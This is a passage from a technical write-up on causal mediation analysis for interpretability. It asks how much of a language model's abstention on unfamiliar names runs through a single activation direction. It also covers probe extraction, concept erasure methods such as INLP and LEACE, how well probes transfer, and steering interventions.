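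Dropping the assumption can greatly limit what an analyst can conclude. Suppose the analyst could only observe a language model, and classed each reading along a direction as high or low. The reading is high for 80% of unknown names and 20% of known ones. The model abstains on 90% of unknown names with high readings and 40% of those with low readings, or 80% of unknown names overall. It abstains on 10% of known names, so the total effect is 70 percentage points. Under the full set of assumptions, if unknown names had the readings of known names, the model would abstain on 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of them. The total indirect effect would then be 80 − 50 = 30 points, or 43% of the total effect.

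If we don't assume cross-world independence, that rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60% under the bounds that Andrews and Didelez describe. The fraction mediated could then be anywhere from 29% to 71%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

### What rerunning the model settles

Robins and Greenland pointed out that checking cross-world independence would take a crossover trial without carryover. The researcher would observe a person under one exposure, restore everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other. This is rarely possible in medicine, but a projection swap does it. A question frame such as "When was the player ___ born?" takes the place of the person, and nothing carries over from James's run to Brown's except the saved reading. Y(a, M(a′)) can therefore be measured, and the range from 29% to 71% shrinks to a single value.

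Rerunning the network also removes mediator–outcome confounding. The topic of a question may affect both the reading and the tendency to abstain, but each comparison keeps the question fixed and changes only the reading. The commit-abstain margin doesn't vary by chance between identical runs, but sampled text does, so an experimenter who uses text as the outcome needs many samples per run or the same random numbers in every run.

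### Do the two prompts differ only in knowledge?

An experimenter can choose which name to insert but not which names the model knows. James and Brown also differ in fame, name length in tokens, how unusual the name is and whether the person exists, and any of these differences could affect abstention. The four runs give the exact effect of replacing one name with the other, but calling that "the effect of not knowing" assumes that knowledge is the only difference that matters. Across many names, fame is an obvious confounder, since it affects whether a model knows a player and may also affect how readily it answers.

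"Unknown" can also mean that a name belongs to an invented player, a real but obscure one, or a famous one whose name the user has misspelled. Consistency, as Zhang and Li define it, rules out multiple versions of an exposure. *Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators* warns that consistency is likely to fail when an exposure has drastically different effects in different subgroups. A study that pools all three kinds of name should therefore at least report the fraction for each kind.

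It is easy to match the two prompts on wording, type of entity and number of tokens in the name, which also aligns the token positions for patching. It is best to decide which names the model knows by using facts other than the one in the test question. Otherwise the experimenter sorts names by the same behavior the study is meant to explain.

Fame is much harder to match because it is the main reason a model knows anyone. One option is to compare two *known* names, one famous and one obscure, as a control. In the invented example, the total effect is 70 points and the total indirect effect is 40, or 57%. Suppose the less famous of two known names raises abstention by 20 points, and restoring the famous name's reading removes all 20. If the effects of fame and knowledge simply add, and the original pairs differed in fame by the same amount, then knowledge accounts for the remaining 50 points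 of total effect and 20 points of indirect effect, so the direction carries 40% of the effect of knowledge.

Another option is to keep the name and change what the model knows about the person, either by putting a short biography of Wilson Brown in the prompt or by training the model on invented facts about him. But a biography adds text that the model can copy, and training changes the weights that process the reading, so each method introduces a difference other than knowledge.

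Close matching can also remove part of the effect under study. If a model treats a person as known partly based on how familiar the name is, then holding familiarity constant removes part of the mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw something similar with indirect object identification. An attention head that helps detect the repeated name ranked second of 144 by total indirect effect when the comparison prompt had no repetition. It dropped out of the top 26 when the names traded places, because both prompts then contained a repetition. It makes sense to report the mediated fraction for both loosely and closely matched pairs, because the two fractions measure different things.

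### Does the direction stand for uncertainty?

The choice of prompts also limits what we can say about what the direction represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover a separate direction for each. Fame and knowledge are similarly indistinguishable in a dataset where every known player is famous. A direction built from that dataset might represent fame, knowledge or a mixture, and a projection swap would give the same fraction whichever label we used.

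The swap must also leave the model in a state it could plausibly reach. Imai and colleagues point out that the usual notation assumes the outcome depends only on the mediator's value, however that value arose. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* lists this as a separate consistency condition for the mixed outcomes. The condition holds exactly for a network's whole state, because identical activations lead to identical outputs. But a reading is only one number, and putting James's reading into Brown's activation can make a vector that neither name would produce. The model's response to such a vector may have little to do with knowledge.

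Swaps are hardest to check when a direction separates known from unknown names perfectly, because no unknown name in the data then has a known-name reading, and every swap creates a combination that the data do not contain. If the separation is imperfect, a partial check is possible. Some unknown names will have known-name readings without any intervention, and the experimenter can test whether the model abstains on them about as often as it does after a swap. The two rates could differ for other reasons, such as those names resembling real ones, but a large gap would be a reason to doubt the swap results.

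### The recanting witness

Measuring the effect along one particular route raises a further difficulty. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates it with the AIDS drug AZT. In the paper's simplified example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then take its no-AZT value where it determines antibiotic use and, at the same time, its AZT value where it affects survival directly.

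Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They prove that the effect cannot be computed when one is present, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this example headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

The proof uses two imaginary worlds in which a hidden factor has three equally likely values. The table gives the witness's state first without the exposure, then with it.

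| Hidden factor | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, then on | on, then on |
| 2 | on, then off | on, then off |
| 3 | on, then off | off, then off |

In both worlds, the witness is on in two-thirds of unexposed cases and one-third of exposed cases, so we cannot tell the worlds apart by experiment. But exposure changes the witness in every case in World 1 and in only a third of cases in World 2. The effect along a single route depends on the pair of values the witness would take in the same individual with and without exposure, and we cannot learn that pair by comparing different individuals.

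Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that every mediator in a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream feeds both the mediator and the path that bypasses it. In a projection swap on the Brown question, v·h takes the value that the earlier layers compute for James, while everything else keeps the values they compute for Brown.

The experimenter can still compute the result. The proof by Avin and colleagues depends on the hidden factor staying unobserved, but an experimenter can run the same question both ways and record both values of the witness. The four runs therefore identify the pure and total indirect effects exactly, for the chosen prompts, direction, layer, token and outcome. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect effect is also a path-specific effect, covering every route through the component while the routes around it keep their unexposed values.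 The total indirect effect adds the interaction with those other routes.

The measured effect of a single route from the direction to the reply can depend on which input the experimenter starts from. Suppose two later attention heads each output exactly the reading m, and the margin is 5 minus the product of their outputs. With readings of 1 for James and 3 for Brown, the margins are 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 9 = −4, and the direction mediates the whole effect of 8. If the experimenter starts from James and gives Brown's reading to only one head, the margin falls from 4 to 5 − 3 × 1 = 2, which suggests that this head's route carries 25% of the effect. Starting from Brown and restoring James's reading for the same head raises the margin from −4 to 2, which suggests 75%. The experimenter can compute both percentages exactly, but the route has no single effect size. Avin and colleagues mention linear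 models as an exception, because effects along different routes add in those models.

### When researchers only measure the mediator

Many studies measure a mediator and include it in a regression without setting its value. These studies still need the usual assumptions of mediation analysis, even when the subject is a neural network. The earlier finding that 71% of steering's effect runs through confidence comes from such a study, so its adjustment for question difficulty matters.

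An example shows how badly this can go. Let u be 0 for a known name and 1 for an unknown one, and let d be the difficulty of the question. Suppose the reading is m = 1 + 2u + d and the margin is 5 − 6u − 2d. The reading has no effect on the margin, so a projection swap would correctly give a mediated fraction of zero. But an analyst who never measured difficulty would regress the margin on u and m. Since d = m − 1 − 2u, the regression finds a perfect fit:

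margin = 7 − 2u − 2m.

An unknown name raises m by 2, and each unit of m appears to lower the margin by 2. The analyst therefore reports an indirect effect of −4 out of a total of −6, or 67%. Measuring difficulty would not be enough in this extreme case, because u and d together determine m. To estimate the separate effect of m by regression, m would have to vary while u and d stay fixed, as the overlap assumption requires.

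For regression with several mediators, Zhang and Li also require that the mediators be measured without error and that no mediator cause another. A reading along a direction meets the first requirement because the experimenter can copy the number from the network, but a model's *stated* confidence is only a noisy indicator of an internal state. Readings at successive layers violate the second requirement because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

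### Sensitivity analysis and other effects

Researchers who cannot rule out confounding can calculate how much of it would overturn their result. Imai and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis for linear models that varies the correlation ρ between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome and tracks how the estimate changes. If the mediator's unexplained part has a standard deviation of 1 and the outcome's has 5, a regression will overstate the mediator's slope by 5ρ. A correlation of 0.4 would then be enough to produce an estimated slope of 2 with no causal effect. The CPR study uses E-values, which measure how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result.

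*Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* addresses the case where treatment changes a confounder. It assumes that treatment moves the confounder in only one direction, which would rule out World 1 in the table above. When the confounder has three levels, some uncertainty about the pairing of its values remains, and a sensitivity parameter covers it. The equivalent step in a patched model is to vary the choices that rerunning the model cannot settle, such as how closely the prompts match on fame, and report how much the fraction changes.

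Interventional effects avoid cross-world quantities, which combine one person's values under two different exposures. Each person is assigned a mediator value drawn at random from those that occur under the other exposure, rather than the value they would have had under it. Suitable experiments can estimate these effects. But *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) argues that, without stronger assumptions, they fail criteria that a measure of mediation should meet.

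An interventional indirect effect can be positive even when the direction mediates nothing on any question. Suppose half the questions in a dataset ask for birth dates and half for shirt numbers. On birth-date questions, an unknown name raises the reading, but the reading doesn't affect the reply. On shirt-number questions, a high reading would make the model abstain, but an unknown name doesn't change the reading. Neither group has a mediated effect, but when the experimenter draws unknown-name readings at random from the whole dataset, half the shirt-number questions receive a high one. This raises abstention by 25 points overall, which is the interventional indirect effect.

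An experimenter can do the same thing by accident in patching, since taking readings from unrelated questions instead of the matched one estimates something close to an interventional effect. Comparing matched readings with these shuffled ones takes only some extra runs. If the known-name reading M(a′) were independent of Y(a, m), both methods would give the same average for unknown names, apart from sampling error. A gap between the averages is evidence against cross-world independence, and a study of people could never obtain such evidence this way.

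The separable effects approach divides the exposure itself. Pearl describes a firm that wants to know what a decision would achieve if a competitor never heard of it. One can treat the decision as two exposures, what the firm does and what it lets the competitor believe, and vary them separately. In a language model, adding the word "famous" before a name might raise its apparent familiarity without supplying a birth date. Four ordinary prompts, with James or Brown and with or without "famous", would then stand in for the four runs, and the model would reach every activation by itself.

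For this to work, the added word must affect the reply *only* through the direction, and the name must affect it only through other routes. Medical researchers usually have to defend such a division on theoretical grounds. In a network, researchers can inspect the rest of the activation, and they will probably find that adding "famous" changed much of it. The name certainly changes the reading along the direction, since the experimenter used such changes to find the direction.

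### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often draw conclusions of a different kind from their evidence. They use Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observation, intervention and counterfactuals, and illustrate it with refusals of harmful requests. Their scheme carries over to abstention:

| Evidence | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
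|---|---|---|
| Observation: readings and replies | The reading predicts abstention | The model uses the reading to decide |
| Intervention: average effect of setting the reading | Setting the reading changes abstention on prompts like those tested | This direction is *the* mechanism of abstention |
| Counterfactual: one question, rerun with another reading | With James's reading, the model would have invented a date for Brown | The same would happen on other questions |

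Two of their case studies apply directly to candidate directions. In one, patching shows that a component is sufficient to change a behavior but not that it is necessary, so they recommend testing both noising and denoising. In the other, steering along a direction controls a behavior but doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to produce it, because the direction may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut.

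In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supports. The audit classified claims by their wording, so "encodes" could count as a counterfactual claim even though many researchers use the word loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the gaps between claims and evidence *potential* and attribute them to the field's immature terminology.

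Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since we can rerun a question with one internal number changed and directly test what the model would have done. They leave open when patching a transformer matches a true counterfactual. Their caution is better founded for claims about concepts. An experimenter can check whether the model would have invented a date if its reading had been 1, but checking whether it would have done so if it had felt sure also requires the reading to represent sureness.

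A LessWrong post, *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, doubts that any formal method can settle that last step, arguing that methods for discovering causal variables rest on assumptions that researchers judge by whether the results look right on examples they already understand. Joshi and colleagues would accept that labels depend on the comparisons available. They reply to skeptics that explicit assumptions at least tell a researcher what to test and what failure to expect. For an "unknown entity" direction, the obvious test is to use obscure players about whom the model answers questions accurately. If their readings look like Wilson Brown's, the direction tracks fame.

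## Finding a candidate direction, and what a probe's accuracy does not show

To find a direction, an experimenter needs a set of prompts, a label for each prompt, and a rule that turns the labeled activations into a vector. A poor choice of any of these can produce a direction that predicts hallucination well but plays little part in causing it.

### Four ways to extract a direction

The simplest rule for finding a candidate direction is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for unknown names and μ₀ is the average for known names.

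Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, looks for a vector θ and a number b that make θ·h + b positive for one class and negative for the other. With labels y of +1 and −1, it minimizes the average of

log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))),

usually with a penalty on the length of θ. This loss rewards only separation of the two classes.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. The experimenter completes each yes-or-no question with both answers and records the two activations. Subtracting the average "yes" activation from every "yes", and likewise for "no", removes most of the difference in wording. A linear probe then turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each answer is true, and training minimizes

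[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling scored higher. Accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after removing the wording may not be knowledge. The method also requires two mutually exclusive answers, so it is better suited to testing whether a statement is true than whether a name is familiar.

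A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry j, called a latent, has a direction dⱼ and a strength aⱼ(h), which is zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The rebuilt activation is the sum of aⱼ(h)dⱼ over all latents, plus a constant. Training penalizes the rebuilding error and the number of active latents.

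Ferrando and colleagues searched such a dictionary for an "unknown entity" latent. They scored each latent separately on players, movies, songs and cities, taking how often it was active on unknown names minus how often it was active on known ones. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, then chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

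A latent's strength differs from the reading dⱼ·h because dictionary directions overlap. If another latent's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with dⱼ, a strength of 4 on that latent adds 2 to the reading along dⱼ. A projection swap along dⱼ would therefore also swap part of the other latent's contribution.

### When the better classifier gives the worse direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a weakness of logistic regression that a two-dimensional example makes clear. Let k be 1 for an unknown name and −1 for a known one. Let f be 1 for a long name and −1 for a short one, with all four combinations equally common. The model represents knowledge along (1, 0) and length along (1, 1), so

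h = k(1, 0) + f(1, 1) = (k + f, f).

| Name | h | Reading along (1, 0) | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, long | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown, short | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Known, long | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Known, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The average is (1, 0) for unknown names and (−1, 0) for known ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which lies exactly along the knowledge direction. Used as a classifier, this direction has an AUC of 0.875 rather than 1, because length also affects the reading.

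When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression converges on the line with the widest margin. Here that gives the direction (1, −1), which has an AUC of 1. But it points 45° away from the knowledge direction, because it is perpendicular to (1, 1) so that length cancels out.

The tilt matters once the experimenter intervenes. Suppose an unknown name is given the reading of a known name of the same length. A projection swap along (1, 0) subtracts (2, 0) from h, which changes only k, from 1 to −1. A swap along (1, −1) subtracts (1, −1), which lowers k by only 1 and also raises f by 1. An experimenter using the second swap would therefore count some of the effect of name length as an effect of knowledge.

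Marks and Tegmark use the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀, as the candidate direction. To classify similar data, they use a corrected vector, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to class. In their interventions, the difference of means usually changed the model's output more than the direction found by logistic regression did.

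The difference of means, however, is vulnerable to confounding. If f averages 0.5 for unknown names and −0.5 for known ones, the difference of means becomes (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), which is 18° away from (2, 0). The widest-margin direction stays at (1, −1) because the four points have not moved. Balancing the prompts on length would correct the difference of means, but experimenters can only balance features they have thought of.

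### The label decides what the direction can mean

Papers on hallucination use several labels that sound alike. These invented cases separate four of them:

| Question and reply | Familiar entity | Answerable | Correct | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James's birth date; the model gives it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LeBron James's birth date; the model gets it wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
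| An obscure player's birth date; the model guesses right | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wilson Brown's birth date; the model invents one | No | No | No | No |
| Wilson Brown's birth date; the model says it doesn't know | No | No | – | Yes |
| Points James will score in his next game; the model says it can't know | Yes | No | – | Yes |

No two columns match. "Correct" is undefined when the model abstains, so a correctness probe is usually trained only on questions the model answered.

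A single study can use one name for two different labels. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicts "truthfulness" on four benchmarks. In three of them, the label records whether a statement in the prompt is true. In the fourth, it records whether the answer the model goes on to write contains an error. Marks and Tegmark use only the first kind of label and explicitly exclude correct question answering. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a model's written reasoning two labels, one for whether that step introduces an error and one for whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. For a Llama model, 38.8% of steps were positive under the first label and 59.0% under the second.

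Different labels can also produce directions that are more similar than the features they are meant to capture. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the name is familiar and the second is 1 if the model has retrieved the fact, so the two features are perpendicular. Half the questions give (1, 1), a quarter give (1, 0) and a quarter give (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 0.67) for the label "familiar" and (0.5, 1) for the label "retrieved". These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87 only because the model never retrieves a fact for an unfamiliar name.

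The label used to measure a mediated fraction should describe the exposure, which is whether the model knows the entity. Ferrando and colleagues label names by this criterion, though they acknowledge that a model may guess some facts correctly about an entity it doesn't know, or fail on the few facts they check. They also found separate latents, apparently for uncertainty, that predict wrong answers.

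The label "will abstain" carries a particular risk. Because a token's score is the product of the final activation and its stored vector, the commit-abstain margin is, apart from a last rescaling step, itself a reading along a direction: the best answering token's stored vector minus the best abstaining token's. At the last layer, this direction mediates the whole effect by construction, and finding it reveals nothing about how the model reached its decision. A probe for abstention late in the network may find something close to it.

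### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also score well because it has memorized its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained a second probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the second probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task selectivity.

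For the early language model ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4 points).

For known and unknown names, the most direct way to prevent memorization from inflating a probe's accuracy is to keep every test name out of the training set. A control task can still help rule out a correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would rescue its answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting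 position. The real probes outperformed control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. The equivalent for hallucination would be to shuffle the "known" and "unknown" labels among equally famous names, so that a probe that only detects fame would do no better than its control.

Marks and Tegmark show that a probe can identify true statements by tracking something that merely correlates with truth. They trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using no factual statements. These probes could still identify true statements about Spanish translations, where a statement's truth and its probability under the model correlate at 0.95. Adding "not" to the statements changes the correlation to −0.89. The probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge.

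### Information the model does not use

A probe can be selective and unaffected by correlated properties, yet still be irrelevant to behavior, because later layers may not use the information it detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing the information. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the probe's directions from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated until the new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how well the language model BERT could still predict words, and compared this with its performance after deleting the same number of random directions.

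| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

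A probe detects phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet removing this information from BERT slightly improves its word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers than the one they edited. Removing information about grammatical relations lowers word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but deleting 738 random directions lowers it by 82, so little of the damage is clearly due to the loss of grammatical information. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

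### Removing one direction and removing all linear information

INLP often has to delete many directions because the probe's direction is not the one that carries the difference between the classes. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. It then derives the smallest edit that achieves this. For two classes with a difference of means d, an overall mean μ and an overall covariance Σ, the formula reduces to

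h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

LEACE measures the label with the corrected classifier, Σ⁻¹d, and subtracts the result along the difference of means, d. Ordinary directional ablation uses one vector for both steps. According to *MidSteer* (2026), ablating a steering direction is the special case of LEACE in which the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations are far from meeting these conditions.

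Four kinds of removal have very different results in the example with name length:

| Removal | What remains of h | Knowledge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the difference of means, (1, 0) | (0, f) | Gone | Partly removed |
| Ablate the logistic direction, (1, −1) | (k/2 + f)(1, 1) | Still present | Mixed with knowledge |
| INLP: ablate (1, −1), then (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Gone | Gone |
| LEACE | f(1, 1) | Gone | Intact |

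The logistic direction classifies perfectly, but ablating it does not remove the intended feature. INLP removes name length along with knowledge. If a model's replies depended only on name length, INLP would still change them, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses knowledge.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that such failures are common. They prove that a widest-margin probe will use other features even when the concept's own features allow 100% accuracy, provided that the other features also separate the examples nearest the boundary. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "never". Removing negation with INLP should therefore not have harmed the classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to that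 of random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, because on a synthetic task the partly edited classifier relied on the unwanted concept more than the original had. Random directions are a weak control for this problem, since they have no special overlap with the correlated features.

LEACE causes much less collateral damage than INLP. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT reduced the number of dimensions by 360 with 20 rounds of INLP, but by only 17 with LEACE. Removal did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the conclusion also depended on the method. But LEACE cannot separate knowledge from a correlate. If the names a model doesn't know tend to be obscure, equalizing the averages for known and unknown names also removes the information about fame that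 correlates with the label.

Removing one direction tests how much behavior depends on the activation's component along it, while removing all linear information about the label tests how much behavior depends on anything at that layer from which a linear probe could recover the label, including fame. With two classes, LEACE needs to remove only one direction, as long as it measures along one vector and subtracts along a different one. Later layers may also rebuild the information from other tokens, so *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it at every layer in turn. Erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

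Both kinds of removal make the reading, or its average, the same across prompts, so they measure something closer to the proportion eliminated than to a mediated fraction. Linear erasure can also leave usable information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples after the class averages match. For example, if known names always score 0, and unknown names score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both classes average 0 but the AUC is 0.75.

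### How well probes transfer

If a direction represented truth or knowledge in general, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or math. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When a penalty forced each probe to use few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

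Other results depend on how much the test data differ from the training data. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports minimal loss when a probe for unsupported statements moves from one news dataset to another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found near-random performance across tasks, and between two datasets that both involve answering questions from a text. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on one collection of hallucinations and tested on another had AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summarization. The training data included summaries but no dialogue, so training on a task does not ensure that a probe performs well on that task in a new dataset.

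Transfer between models can mean applying a probe to text that other models wrote or to those models' activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used one model's activations to check other models' text, and AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its same-model value. However, a direction belongs to the activation space of the model it came from. When *CHORD* (2026) applied a probe trained on one model's activations directly to another model's, performance dropped to near chance.

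*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found broader transfer. Its probes had AUCs above 0.95 within each domain and transferred well across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on a dataset where the user asks for dishonesty, so that *true* statements count as lies, scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the probe partly separates true statements from false ones but ranks them in reverse, so much of this failure comes from how the training data was labeled.

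Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all domains together, and it worked on all of them. This is consistent with Azizian and colleagues, who found that mixing tasks did not help when the mixture left out the task used for testing. When they included every task, performance came close to that of the task-specific probes. Adding the separate probes together also came close. A direction that works on all domains may therefore be a sum of narrower ones. Ying and colleagues consider the same explanation, partly because steering along their general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers.

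Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues replace it with

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore give almost the same readings. Further training can also change the picture: a probe trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in a 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in its chat version. An experimenter should therefore extract the direction again for each model version and test it on the kind of question used to measure the mediated fraction.

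### Variance explained and fraction mediated

Even on the right data, a reading can explain a much larger or smaller share of the variance than the share of the effect it mediates. In the first made-up model, the margin is 5 − m − 6u, which is always 4 when m is 1 and −4 when m is 3. The reading therefore explains 100% of the margin's variance but mediates only 25% of the effect.

For the opposite case, let the margin be 8 − 4m + g, where g depends on how the question is worded and is 8 or −8 equally often for both kinds of name. Changing the name moves m from 1 to 3 and lowers the margin by 8, all of it through m, so the fraction mediated is 100%. In a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown names, the m term contributes 16 to the margin's variance and g contributes 64, so the reading explains 16/80, or 20%, of it. Wording varies between questions but stays the same within each matched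 pair, so it lowers the variance explained without affecting the fraction mediated.

The direction's share of the variance in the *activations* is just as uninformative. The reading m has a variance of 1, so if the activations had a total variance of 1,000, the direction would account for 0.1% of it and still mediate the whole effect.

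## Ways of intervening on one direction

To measure a mediated fraction, an experimenter has to change the reading while the model runs. The usual interventions all have the form

h′ = h + cv,

which moves the activation along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. They differ only in how they set c.

### Four formulas

The last column applies each formula to the Wilson Brown question in the first made-up model. The margin there is 5 − m − 6u, the readings are 1 for James and 3 for Brown, and the total effect is 8.

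| Intervention | Formula | New reading | Rise in Brown's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection swap | h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v | The source prompt's reading | 2 |
| Ablation to zero | h′ = h − (v·h)v | 0 | 3 |
| Ablation to the mean | h′ = h + (m̄ − v·h)v | The average reading m̄, here 2 | 1 |
| Steering | h′ = h + αv | The old reading plus α | −α |

The first three formulas work only if v has length 1. If v had length 2, a swap would overshoot by a factor of four, because v enters the formula twice.

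A swap gives the total or the pure indirect effect, depending on which name the question contains. Ablating the direction in both prompts gives the controlled direct effect. Fixing the reading at any value shrinks the gap between the names from 8 to 6, so the proportion eliminated is 25%. Ablating only the Brown prompt, as in the table, doesn't give either kind of fraction. The result of mean ablation also depends on the dataset. If half the names are unknown, the average reading is 2 and Brown's margin rises by 1. If only a tenth are unknown, the average is 1.2 and the margin rises by 1.8.

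Steering estimates how the model responds to a dose, a fixed shift along v. The natural dose is v·(μ₁ − μ₀), the difference between the average readings for unknown and known names. If v is μ₁ − μ₀ scaled to length one, this dose equals the length of μ₁ − μ₀. It moves the average reading exactly as far as swapping does, but it shifts every prompt's reading by the same amount, while a swap gives each prompt its partner's reading.

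### Why control is weak evidence of normal use

A direction can control a behavior without normally mediating it, because later layers may respond to readings that ordinary prompts never produce.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which successful control was especially misleading. They steered Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they used probes to select the 16 heads that best predicted truthfulness, then added a multiple of the difference of means to each head's output at every generated token. This worked much better than doing the same at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

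They then replaced the difference of means with edits trained to make truthful answers more likely. Edits at random heads often worked as well as edits at the selected heads, and about as well as training the output weights of every head. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked just as well, and none of the five had high probing accuracy.

The experiment shows that edits at many places in a network can control a behavior, so a successful edit at one place is weak evidence that the behavior normally depends on that place. It doesn't show that arbitrary directions steer well, because the trained edits had more freedom than ordinary steering. Training chose the vector and let its strength vary with the input.

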